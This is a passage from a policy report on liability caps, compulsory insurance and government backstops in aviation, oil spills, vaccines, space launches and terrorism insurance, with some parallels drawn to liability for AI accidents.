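Japan's airlines gave up the cap voluntarily in 1992, and most large airlines followed through an industry agreement later in the decade. The Montreal Convention of 1999 made the change permanent. Its preamble mentions consumers' interests, whereas Warsaw's negotiators had been more concerned with investors. An airline is now strictly liable up to a threshold. Above that, it must pay the full loss unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was entirely to blame. The threshold was originally 100,000 special drawing rights, a unit based on several major currencies. The International Civil Aviation Organization reviews it for inflation every five years and raised it to 151,880 (about $200,000)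 in December 2024, according to its *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024).

People on the ground are the closer parallel to the victims of an AI accident. American law sets no general cap on what they can claim from an airline, but in 2022 it required airlines to carry only $300,000 of insurance per person and $20 million per aircraft for them, according to SWK's *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*. If a plane hit a block of flats and each victim was owed $300,000, the required cover would run out at the 67th victim. Large airlines usually carry far more, partly because the companies that lease them aircraft require it.

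### The Oil Pollution Act

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, but passed the Oil Pollution Act within seventeen months of the spill. The Act made the owner or operator of a ship or oil facility strictly liable for clean-up and damage. It also set aside the *Robins* rule for oil spills, so a fisherman or hotel owner can claim for income lost to polluted water without owning the water. If the *Dali* had closed Baltimore's harbour with a large oil spill instead of wreckage, some of the claimants whom Judge Bredar turned away would have had a better case.

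The Act still capped liability. A large tanker's owner owed at most $1,200 per gross ton, or about $114 million for a ship the size of the *Exxon Valdez*. Exxon spent around $2.1 billion cleaning up that ship's spill. The operator of an offshore well owed the whole cost of the clean-up but no more than $75 million for other damage. Neither cap applies if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the breach of a federal safety rule.

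**Proof of funds.** The owner or operator of a ship over 300 gross tons must show the US Coast Guard that it can pay claims up to the ship's liability cap, usually through an insurer's guarantee, and victims can sue the guarantor directly. The mutual insurers that covered most of the world's ships refused to give these guarantees because they would face direct lawsuits in American courts without some of their usual defences. As the deadline for tankers approached at the end of 1994, shipowners warned that oil deliveries to the United States might stop. New specialist companies then offered the guarantees, and deliveries continued. Most owners kept their cover from the mutual insurers and paid extra for the guarantee.

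Congress financed the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund with a tax of 5 cents on each barrel of oil. The fund can pay for clean-up and damage when the spiller is unknown, insolvent or protected by a liability cap. Congress let the tax lapse at the end of 1994, restored it in 2006 and later raised it to 9 cents.

In 2004 the tanker *Athos I* hit an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River and leaked about 264,000 gallons of oil. The owner's liability was capped at about $45 million, but it spent far more than that on the clean-up, and the fund reimbursed it for $88 million. Oil buyers therefore initially paid the cost above the cap, through the tax. The government later sought to recover the fund's money from CITGO, the company that had ordered the oil, because its contract had promised the ship a safe berth. The Supreme Court upheld CITGO's liability in 2020. By then Congress had raised the cap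 by more than half for tankers with double hulls and by 150% for those without.

### Deepwater Horizon and the $75 million cap

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. In its 2015 settlement with the federal and state governments, BP agreed to pay $8.1 billion for harm to natural resources and $5.9 billion for the economic losses of states and local governments. The $75 million cap covered both kinds of damage, and the two sums come to nearly 190 times that amount. BP paid billions more to businesses and individuals. It later put its total cost at around $65 billion, but much of that was for clean-up and fines, which the cap never covered.

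The cap did not limit what BP paid, partly because BP chose not to use it. Under heavy pressure from the White House, the company promised within weeks to pay all legitimate claims, and it set aside $20 billion for them. It could afford to, having made more than $16 billion in profit the year before, and it wanted to keep drilling in the Gulf. BP would probably have lost the cap anyway, because a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent.

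The rig's owner, Transocean, tried to use a different cap, asking a court to limit its liability under the 1851 Act to about $27 million. Nearly all of that sum was what Transocean had earned from the job, because the sunken rig was worth almost nothing.

If the well had instead belonged to an operator worth $1 billion, the law would have required it to prove that it could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the size of the worst spill it might cause. Clean-up cost BP about $14 billion, and since no cap applied to that, the clean-up bill alone would have bankrupted the smaller operator. The trust fund could then pay at most $1 billion for any one spill. Even if the company's other creditors had taken nothing, its assets and the fund together would have provided $2 billion, about a seventh of the clean-up cost. If a court had found the operator grossly negligent and removed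 the cap on damages, victims would still have received no more money.

Part-owners of the well might have filled some of the gap. BP's two partners together paid it about $5 billion to settle their share. But a small operator's partners might well have been no richer than the operator itself.

After the spill, some senators proposed raising the $75 million cap to $10 billion. Opponents said that only the largest oil companies could then afford to drill, and the bills failed. They were probably right about small operators. But a driller that can stay in business only because it will not have to pay for a large spill is the kind of company that, in Shavell's model, takes on projects worth less than the harm they cause.

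### Whether liability reduced oil spills

Tankers spilled much less oil in American waters after 1990 than before. In 1998 a committee of the National Research Council attributed the drop partly to owners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them, and partly to stricter inspections by ports, charterers and the societies that certify ships. This was an expert judgment, and the committee could not measure how much each cause contributed.

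The main rival explanation is the double hull, a second layer of steel that can keep the oil in when the outer one is pierced. The Oil Pollution Act required double hulls on new tankers and phased out most older ones by 2015. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin (2011) studied American accidents between 2001 and 2008 and estimated that a double hull reduced the size of a tanker's spill by 62% and a barge's by 20%. But double hulls can't explain much of the improvement in the early 1990s, because few tankers had them yet. Liability, inspections and the shock of the *Exxon Valdez* more likely explain those years. Some of the improvement may also have been luck, since almost any decade would look better than one that included the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

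Other countries are a useful check because their tankers mostly came under a different international system of caps and compulsory insurance. ITOPF, which advises shipowners on spills, recorded an average of about 25 spills of more than 700 tonnes a year worldwide in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s. The biggest fall came before the American law existed, so much of the improvement was due to better navigation and international safety rules.

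The Act may also have moved some of the risk to companies less able to pay for a spill. In 1990 Shell said it would stop sending its own tankers to almost all American ports, which left independent shipowners to carry the oil. Under the Act, a cargo owner is not liable if someone else's ship spills the oil. Companies don't have to say why they charter ships, but Ringleb and Wiggins's study of hazardous industries would predict this response.

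### How caps lose value and what makes lawmakers change them

Congress and treaty negotiators usually wrote a cap as a fixed sum and then left it alone while prices rose.

| Cap | Period without an increase | Value lost to inflation | What led to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 per air passenger | 1966 to the mid-1990s | About 80% | Airlines waived it |
| $420 per ton for deaths and injuries at sea | 1984 to 2026 | About two thirds | No change yet |
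| $75 million for offshore wells | 1990 to 2014 | About 45% | Deepwater Horizon |
| $1,200 per ton for tankers | 1990 to 2006 | About 35% | *Athos I* spill |

The Oil Pollution Act required the government to adjust its caps for inflation, but officials did not change the offshore cap for 24 years. They raised it to about $134 million in 2014 and $168 million in 2023, which roughly restored its original value. The review of the airline threshold has worked better, perhaps because it follows a fixed five-year schedule and increases take effect unless a majority of member countries object.

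Disasters prompted most of the other changes, which were often narrow. After a 2019 fire killed 34 people on the dive boat *Conception*, its owner sought to reduce its liability to zero because the burned boat was worthless. Congress responded by excluding small passenger vessels from the 1851 Act but kept the cap for other vessels. Aviation is a partial exception, since its two largest cap increases followed years of American complaints rather than any single crash.

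Almost all these caps also stop applying if the company has behaved badly enough, which changes the incentives of a company with plenty of assets a good deal. Suppose gross negligence would cost it $14 billion and ordinary carelessness $75 million. It has a strong reason to avoid gross negligence, but much less reason to be more careful than that. It also can't be sure what a court will count as gross negligence after a disaster, so it may take extra care. An insurer setting a premium faces the same uncertainty, because it can't treat the cap as the most it will have to pay. A company with only $150 million can lose at most $75 million more through gross negligence than through ordinary carelessness, so the exception does little to make it more careful.

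## Vaccines, space launches and terrorism: when the government takes over the loss

When the *Dali* hit the Baltimore bridge, nobody had settled who would pay for damage above the shipowner's cap. For childhood vaccines, rocket launches and terrorist attacks, Congress arranged in advance for public money to cover losses that would otherwise fall on a company, its insurer or the victims. The arrangements differ in what triggers a payment, who funds it, what the company still pays and whether taking precautions reduces that amount.

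| What Congress protects | Trigger | Source of the money | What the company still pays | Reward for care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines | An injury the vaccine probably caused | A tax on each dose | The tax, and damages in a few kinds of lawsuit | Very little |
| Emergency vaccines and drugs | A serious injury, with strong proof of the cause | Taxpayers | Almost nothing | None, short of wilful misconduct |
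| Rocket launches | Damage above the required insurance | Taxpayers, if Congress votes the money | A premium, and any damage above the government's layer | Some |
| Terrorism insurance | A certified attack with large insured losses | Taxpayers, then a surcharge on business policies | The insurer pays a deductible and a fifth of the rest | Depends on how insurers set premiums |

### Vaccine makers and the tax on each dose

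In the early 1980s many American parents believed that the DTP vaccine, against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, had given their children seizures and brain damage. Families filed nine lawsuits against its makers between 1978 and 1981. By the middle of the decade they were filing more than 200 a year, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American makers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. A production problem at Lederle in 1984 led to shortages. By 1986 the company was charging $11.40 a dose and setting aside about $8 of that for lawsuits.

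Later research pointed to other causes for most of the brain damage blamed on the whooping cough vaccine, including a rare genetic epilepsy. Taking more care can't prevent harm the vaccine doesn't cause, so a company can only reduce its liability for that harm by selling less vaccine. More children then catch whooping cough, including some whose parents would not have bought the vaccine anyway. The protection vaccines give to people who don't buy them is a common argument for spending public money on them. Tran questions whether this argument extends to private technologies that do not clearly produce public goods.

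In 1986 Congress created a no-fault programme, in which a victim need not prove that anyone was careless. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The victim files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the maker. Until the programme has dealt with it, the victim generally can't sue the maker for more than $1,000.
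2. A court officer called a special master decides the petition. If the injury is on an official list and began within the listed time, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the victim must show that it more likely than not did.
3. A victim who accepts the award gives up the right to sue. One who rejects it can go to court, but not over unavoidable side effects.

In *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court interpreted that last exclusion to bar every claim that the maker should have designed a safer vaccine. Victims can still sue over a contaminated batch, for example.

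The programme had decided 26,670 petitions by August 2026 and compensated almost exactly half, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that runs the programme. More than 4,300 of the dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, mostly of claims that vaccines had caused autism, a theory the special masters had rejected after long test cases. Of the petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 and since decided, 74% succeeded, or about two awards for every million doses distributed. Most were settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine had caused the injury.

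Claimants have received $5.0 billion and their lawyers $650 million, so 88% of the payouts reached claimants, against about 42% in the asbestos cases. The programme's share would be slightly lower if it counted the special masters, government lawyers and medical reviewers, whom Congress pays for separately. A decision takes two to three years on average. The awards for pain and suffering and for a death have stayed at $250,000 since 1986, and inflation has removed about two thirds of their value.

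The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so the tax on a measles, mumps and rubella shot is $2.25 (HRSA, 2025). Congress originally set the tax roughly according to risk. It was $4.56 on a dose of DTP and 6 cents on a dose without the whooping-cough part, which parents had blamed for injuries. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with the flat one, so a maker whose vaccine injures twice as many people as a rival's now pays the same tax. Makers also pay for mistakes they can't control. By the late 2010s, about half of new petitions concerned shoulder injuries, which usually happen when someone puts the needle in the wrong place.

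This leaves it mainly to regulators to reward or enforce care. In 1999 federal monitoring linked a new rotavirus vaccine to blocked bowels in infants, and its maker withdrew it within months. Regulation worked well here, but the side effect appeared soon after vaccination, in a country that was already looking for it. The two dissenting justices in *Bruesewitz* worried about a different case, in which a vaccine meets the regulator's standard but its maker knows how to make a better one.

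### Proposals to change the vaccine programme

Claimants filed 62% more petitions in 2025 than ten years earlier, but the law still allows only eight special masters to decide them, and more than 3,400 petitions were pending. In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the programme broken and promised to fix it. The same month Representative Paul Gosar introduced a bill to let people sue vaccine makers directly, which would undo the 1986 bargain.

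Kennedy could also change the programme by amending the official list of injuries, without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service noted in May 2026 that, according to news reports, he was expected to try to add autism or brain inflammation, and that opponents could challenge the change in court. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, but autism would still get the legal presumption if it were listed.

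No-fault compensation is affordable only if the list of injuries that qualify is fairly strict. About one American child in 31 has an autism diagnosis, or roughly 116,000 of the children born each year. If a tenth of them received the vaccine programme's average award of $378,000, the cost would be about $4.4 billion a year. The programme now spends about $200 million a year and its trust fund holds a little over $4 billion, so Congress would have to raise the vaccine tax, cut the awards or use other public money.

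### Emergency vaccines and near-total immunity

Covid-19 vaccines fall under a much harsher scheme, with roots in the swine flu scare of 1976. Insurers refused to cover the makers of the swine flu vaccine, so Congress agreed that people would sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers. About 45 million Americans had the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign over reports of a paralysing nerve disorder. The government eventually paid about $90 million in claims.

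In 2005 Congress passed a general law for such emergencies, the PREP Act. Once the health secretary declares an emergency, anyone who makes, distributes or gives a listed vaccine, drug or device is immune from lawsuits over it, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The Covid-19 declaration runs to the end of 2029, according to GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*. Injured people can apply to the taxpayer-funded Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. It pays medical bills, some lost wages and a death benefit, but not legal fees or compensation for pain. Claimants cannot appeal to a court, and they must apply within a year of getting the vaccine, whereas the ordinary programme allows three years from the first symptom.

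The Covid-19 figures to June 2026 come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

| Covid-19 claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Still waiting | 6,745 |
| Decided | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid so far | 60 |

Officials have accepted 1.5% of the claims they have decided. Three quarters of the refusals were for a missed deadline or missing medical records, so they are little evidence of whether the product injured the person. Excluding those refusals and claims for products outside the programme, the acceptance rate was 7%, still far below the 74% in the ordinary programme. The claims may be weaker on average, because publicity about the vaccines probably prompted many people to apply. But the programme also requires "compelling, reliable, valid" evidence of a direct cause, which is hard to produce for a new product.

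The programme was also unprepared for a pandemic. It received 491 claims in its first decade and then 27 times as many over Covid-19, according to MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024).

Several companies developed and sold vaccines within a year, as Congress had wanted. But governments had also promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses, so nobody can tell how much of the speed was due to the immunity. The makers had little to fear from lawsuits by injured patients, but they still had good reason to be careful because they had to answer to the regulator and could lose the public's trust.

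### Rocket launches and the return of liability

A crashing rocket can kill people who had nothing to do with the launch, so launches illustrate the problem of harm to outsiders better than vaccines do. Treaties from 1967 and 1972 already required the federal government to pay for damage that American launches did in other countries, even when a private company owned the rocket. In 1988 Congress divided the loss from a launch accident into three layers.

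1. The launch company insures against claims by third parties, up to an amount that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates for each launch. The law limits this amount to $500 million, or less if insurers don't offer that much at a reasonable price.
2. The government may pay claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). This was about $3 billion in 2013, as Cackley told Congress for GAO, and is roughly $4 billion at today's prices.
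3. The launch company is liable again for everything above that, as *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* notes.

The required insurance is often about $100 million. For the ninth flight of SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever built, the FAA required the full $500 million, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval*. Occupational Health & Safety's *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* reported in 2012 that companies were paying premiums of about 1% of the amount covered, or $1 million for a typical launch.

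The FAA calls the insured amount the "maximum probable loss". Federal regulations define this to include any third-party loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. If the calculation is right, the chance of the government paying is below one in ten million per launch, except where the $500 million limit applies. Even if the government then paid the whole $4 billion, the expected subsidy would be trivial, at most $400 per launch.

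But nobody can check the calculation against experience, because the FAA licensed only about 676 launches and re-entries between 1989 and 2023, far too few to test a one-in-ten-million estimate. The result also depends on the value of a casualty, which the FAA puts at $3 million, so $100 million covers 33 people. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024. A court might well award less, but at that value the same accident would cost more than $450 million.

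In 2024 an industry committee asked the FAA to count only losses with at least a one-in-a-million chance of happening when setting insurance requirements. In a report included in FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), the committee also argued that most of the industry could not realistically buy $300 million to $400 million of cover. The change would reduce the required insurance, so the government's cover would begin at a smaller loss. The expected subsidy per launch could rise tenfold without a vote in Congress.

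The scheme gives companies some reason to be careful, because a company that chooses a flight path over fewer people needs less insurance. At a 1% premium, cutting the requirement from $500 million to $100 million saves about $4 million per launch. The FAA also has to license the launch. But once a company has bought $100 million of insurance, it pays the same whether an accident does $200 million of damage or $4 billion. It becomes liable again only for damage above roughly $4.1 billion, which a start-up could not pay anyway, though a rich company could lose money.

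Victims of a launch accident can't count on the government's layer of compensation, because the law does not set the money aside. The executive branch would have to send Congress a compensation plan, and Congress could refuse to fund it. For example, Congress might not want to help the victims of a foreign launch company operating under an American licence (Ground Based Space Matters, *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”*, 2018).

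No claim had reached the government's layer by 2012, and no accident since appears to have done so. Starship's first launch in 2023 broke windows and covered parts of Port Isabel, Texas, in dust, but the required insurance could cover losses of that size. Congress has kept the government's layer temporary but has repeatedly renewed it, most recently through September 2028, according to SpaceNews. Supporters point to competitors abroad. GAO found that China, France and Russia promised to cover launch losses without limit.

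### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Before September 2001, ordinary business policies covered terrorism, either expressly or by not excluding it (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Insurers charged almost nothing for this coverage. The attacks then cost them more than $30 billion. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, began to exclude terrorism, and ordinary insurers followed. Lenders hesitated to finance large buildings that nobody would insure against terrorism.

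Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. In return, the Treasury pays part of the claims. It must first certify the event as an act of terrorism, which it can do only if losses exceed $5 million. It pays only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance the Act covers, plus 20% of its losses above the deductible.

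An insurer with $5 billion in such premiums and $6 billion in claims from one attack first pays a $1 billion deductible. It then pays $1 billion of the remaining $5 billion, and the Treasury pays $4 billion. If other insurers had only small losses, the Treasury would then have to collect $5.6 billion, or 140% of what it had paid, through a surcharge on business policies across the country. The government would in effect be lending the money at a profit, and businesses that the attack had not touched would repay most of it. After a much larger attack, recovering some or all of the Treasury's money would be optional. Neither insurers nor the government owes anything for losses above $100 billion in a year.

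Congress renewed the Act in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and it now expires on 31 December 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034 (IA Magazine, *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension without opposition on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The two versions differ on some thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). The House was due to vote on a terrorism insurance bill in the week of 7 December.

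The Act lapsed once, for 12 days after it expired at the end of 2014. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (2026), from the office of Senator Mike Crapo, a sponsor of the extension, says that exclusions insurers had prepared took effect automatically and removed cover from policyholders without notice. The lapse was too short to show whether private insurers would have returned to the market.

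The programme has never paid a claim. The Treasury did not certify even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism. Insurers have collected tens of billions of dollars in terrorism premiums and paid the government nothing in advance for its share of the risk. Investors did not react as if this apparent subsidy were generous. Jeffrey Brown and colleagues (2004) examined share prices around 13 events leading up to the Act. Property insurers' shares gained nothing on balance, perhaps because the insurers lost the right to refuse terrorism cover. Shares in construction, banking and several other industries that were supposed to benefit mostly fell. The researchers suggested, among other explanations, that the Act made investors expect less federal aid after an attack.

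There is little direct evidence on moral hazard, because no certified attack has tested the programme. Cheap insurance could lead a building's owner to spend less on barriers and guards. Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani (2005) argued that this might sometimes be good for society, since guarding one building may divert the attacker to the one next door. That defence of subsidised insurance depends on an attacker who chooses targets, so it does not apply to reactor or launch accidents, where one operator's extra care does not make a neighbour's accident more likely.

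### The SAFETY Act: protection in exchange for approval

Congress also worried in 2002 that companies would not sell bomb detectors and security services if one missed bomb could ruin them. The SAFETY Act lets a company apply to the Department of Homeland Security for protection from liability before any attack. Officials check whether the product works and is safe, and decide what insurance the company must carry.

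The basic approval, called designation, caps the company's liability for an attack at the amount of that insurance. A higher approval, called certification, gives the company a defence that may remove its liability altogether. If a designated scanner misses a bomb that does $1 billion of harm and the required insurance is $50 million, victims can collect up to $50 million from the scanner's maker. The Act provides no public money for the other $950 million.

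Unlike the flat vaccine tax, the review gives a company a reason to show that its product is safe before selling it. After approval, the company has less reason to pay for improvements that officials haven't asked for. But it has to renew its designation after several years, and it risks losing the designation if it makes the product worse.

The protection is also less certain than it looks. In 2017 a gunman firing from a Las Vegas hotel killed 60 people at a concert below. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, had hired a SAFETY Act-certified security company for the concert. In 2018 MGM asked federal courts to rule that the Act barred the victims' claims, although Homeland Security had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled for $800 million before any court ruled, and its insurers paid most of it.

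### Rescue without a promise

Governments often pay for losses even when they haven't promised to. Eleven days after the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It limited the liability of the airlines whose planes had been hijacked to the insurance they already held. Congress also created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead, which eventually paid out about $7 billion of taxpayers' money. Claimants gave up the right to sue the airlines.

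Companies that have watched such a rescue may expect another. In Shavell's model, owners who think there is a probability r that the government will pay the claims for them minimise x + p(x)(1 − r)y rather than x + p(x)y. In the running example, if the owners of a $100 billion company think r is 0.5, they take only as much care as the owners of a $50 billion company, and the chance of an accident doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If they think r is 0.8, the chance rises to 0.5%. This can happen even if the government has said nothing and the owners' guess is wrong, because they choose how much care to take before anyone finds out.

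Lenders also have less reason to charge careless borrowers more, or to insist on safeguards, when they expect the government to rescue the borrower after a disaster. TEPCO's bondholders lost nothing after Fukushima, which must have encouraged lenders to other utilities to feel safe.

The best evidence on how expected rescues affect risk-taking comes from banking, where rescues are common enough to study statistically. Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter (2012) used political differences between German regions to estimate how likely each bank was to be rescued. A large increase in that likelihood raised a bank's chance of getting into serious trouble from 6.6% to 9.4%. Banks take financial risks for direct profit, so the effect on safety work in other industries could be smaller.

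Federal flood insurance shows that a public programme can also need a bailout. Kousky and Macauley (2009) point out that its premiums did not cover the cost of catastrophes such as Hurricane Katrina, so taxpayers were likely to pay those claims. In 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt.

Few people would believe a government that said it would never rescue anyone, because helping is usually popular and often right once thousands of victims are unpaid or a city is about to lose its electricity. Tom LaTourrette and Noreen Clancy of RAND (2014) estimated that ending the terrorism insurance programme could cost the government more after most attacks, because fewer businesses would have insurance and Congress would send more disaster aid.

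The damage to incentives depends on who gets the money. If the government pays victims and then collects what it can from the company, the owners can still lose everything they invested. The oil spill fund worked this way when the government pursued CITGO. If the government keeps the company in business for its owners or lenders, or cancels its liability as it did for the airlines, those owners and lenders lose less and have less reason to insist on care.

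In a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he expected the government to end up as the "insurer of last resort" for AI. He later explained that he meant catastrophes too large for anyone else to handle, and that he did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had meanwhile ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five leading developers and others would replace any that failed. Governments can more easily let a company fail if the company has rivals, an option Japan did not really have with Tokyo's electricity supplier. Competition would help less if hospitals and government departments had built their work around the failed company's models, or if the same accident had shaken investors' confidence in all five.

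## Whether limiting liability helps useful technology along

The first international airlines, the suppliers of the first nuclear reactors and the vaccine makers that left the market in the 1980s all wanted protection from lawsuits. In each case, supporters argued that without it, investors or manufacturers would stay away and the public would lose something useful. Economists have a theory that supports this argument and have tested parts of it on research spending, medical implants and small aircraft.

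### Paying for benefits with a cap or a subsidy

A new technology often benefits people who never pay its maker. Rivals copy it, other industries build on it, and competition passes much of the gain on to customers as lower prices. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. If a company must pay for all the harm it does to outsiders but collects almost nothing for the good it does them, it may abandon a project that would benefit the public overall. A liability cap might persuade the company to go ahead with such a project.

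Suppose, with invented figures, that a project earns a company $80 million and gives another $100 million in benefits to people who pay nothing. Its expected harm to outsiders is $140 million, or $80 million if the company spends $20 million on safeguards. With a liability cap, the company expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, because most of it comes from accidents whose damage far exceeds the cap.

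| Policy | What the company does | Company's profit | Net gain to society | Outsiders' uncompensated losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | Abandons the project, which would lose $20 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Liability cap | Goes ahead without safeguards | $45 million | $40 million | $105 million |
| Full liability and a $30 million subsidy | Goes ahead with safeguards | $10 million | $80 million | $0 |

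The cap leaves society better off than full liability alone, but the subsidy does twice as much good, because the company still has to pay for any harm and so still buys the safeguards. A cap is also worth most to the projects that could cause the largest accidents, regardless of how much good they do. A government can try to aim a research grant, prize or tax credit at the benefits, though it may measure them badly and has to find the money. A cap costs the treasury nothing when it becomes law, which probably explains some of its appeal to legislators.

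Another argument for caps doesn't depend on unpaid benefits. If courts award more than the harm done, or award damages erratically, a cap may bring what a company expects to pay closer to the harm it causes. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) contends that American courts do both and are especially hard on new products with uncertain risks.

### Research spending at low and high liability costs

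Liability makes a new product more expensive to sell, but it also makes a safer design more valuable to the manufacturer, and either effect could be larger. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) estimated the net effect by comparing large American manufacturers with different liability insurance costs. Where those costs were low or moderate, companies with higher costs did more research and introduced more new products. At the sample average, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. Where costs were very high, higher costs were associated with less research.

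If liability costs cause that pattern, a cap would encourage research only in industries where those costs are extreme, and might discourage it elsewhere. But a company that launches many new products may both spend more on research and attract more lawsuits, without the lawsuits causing the research. Viscusi accepts that the causes are hard to separate.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, describe an earlier study of theirs that comes closer to testing a cap. After some American states passed laws reducing doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, medical device patenting fell in those states relative to others. Presumably, doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

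Viscusi cites a result more favourable to caps, in which Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd estimated that state limits on liability prevented a net 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, excluding road accidents. That is a large effect to infer from comparisons between states that were changing in many other ways.

### Medical implants and a five-cent component

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of plastic from the chemical company DuPont, which earned a few thousand dollars from supplying it. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which still had money. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

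Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. DuPont and several other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, including pacemakers and heart valves. In an industry survey from the time, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier would withdraw rather than raise its price. If the supplier charges p, a share 1 − p of the implant makers will buy. Each sale brings an expected lawsuit cost of l, so the supplier's profit is (p − l)(1 − p), which is highest at p = (1 + l)/2. With no lawsuits, the supplier charges 0.5 and sells to half the market. If l is 0.6, it charges 0.8 and sells to a fifth. Once l reaches 1, no price that anyone would pay covers the cost, so the supplier leaves, and implant makers lose their materials even if nobody has sued them.

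Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures could have put inventors off. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Patents on the plastics did not fall, since implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but this rough figure does not fully subtract the harm some of those devices would have done.

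In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of raw materials from implant lawsuits unless they helped design or make the implant, or the material itself was defective. Within four or five years, patenting of implants had recovered relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence that the Act helped, because implant makers had also found new materials and offered their suppliers insurance.

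This is good evidence that liability can hold back a useful technology, but it does not support a cap. The 1998 law left implant makers fully liable and protected only companies that knew little about how their materials would be used. The law resembles the exclusive liability of nuclear operators in that respect. The trouble also began because Vitek could not pay the damages it owed. If it had carried enough insurance, its patients would have had much less reason to pursue DuPont.

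Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI, where many small firms build on a large supplier's product. A developer might refuse to let medical start-ups use its model if it expected to pay for their mistakes. But a developer can test its model on medical questions and monitor or restrict what customers do with it, whereas DuPont could hardly have tested its plastic for every possible use.

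Lawsuits against the makers themselves had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product of the type in dispute. Its other product lines were unaffected, its patenting did not slow, and applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones. The lawsuits probably delayed many products rather than preventing them, but seven years is a long time for a patient who needs a better device.

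### Old aircraft and the people who fly them

American manufacturers sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Lawsuits multiplied over much of that period, and a manufacturer could be sued over any plane it had ever built, including those from the 1930s that were still flying. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They blamed this increase for a 90% drop in sales, and estimated that the ageing of the fleet then raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. If so, liability meant to make flying safer made it more dangerous by keeping people in old planes. But recession, high interest rates and a surplus of used aircraft also hurt sales.

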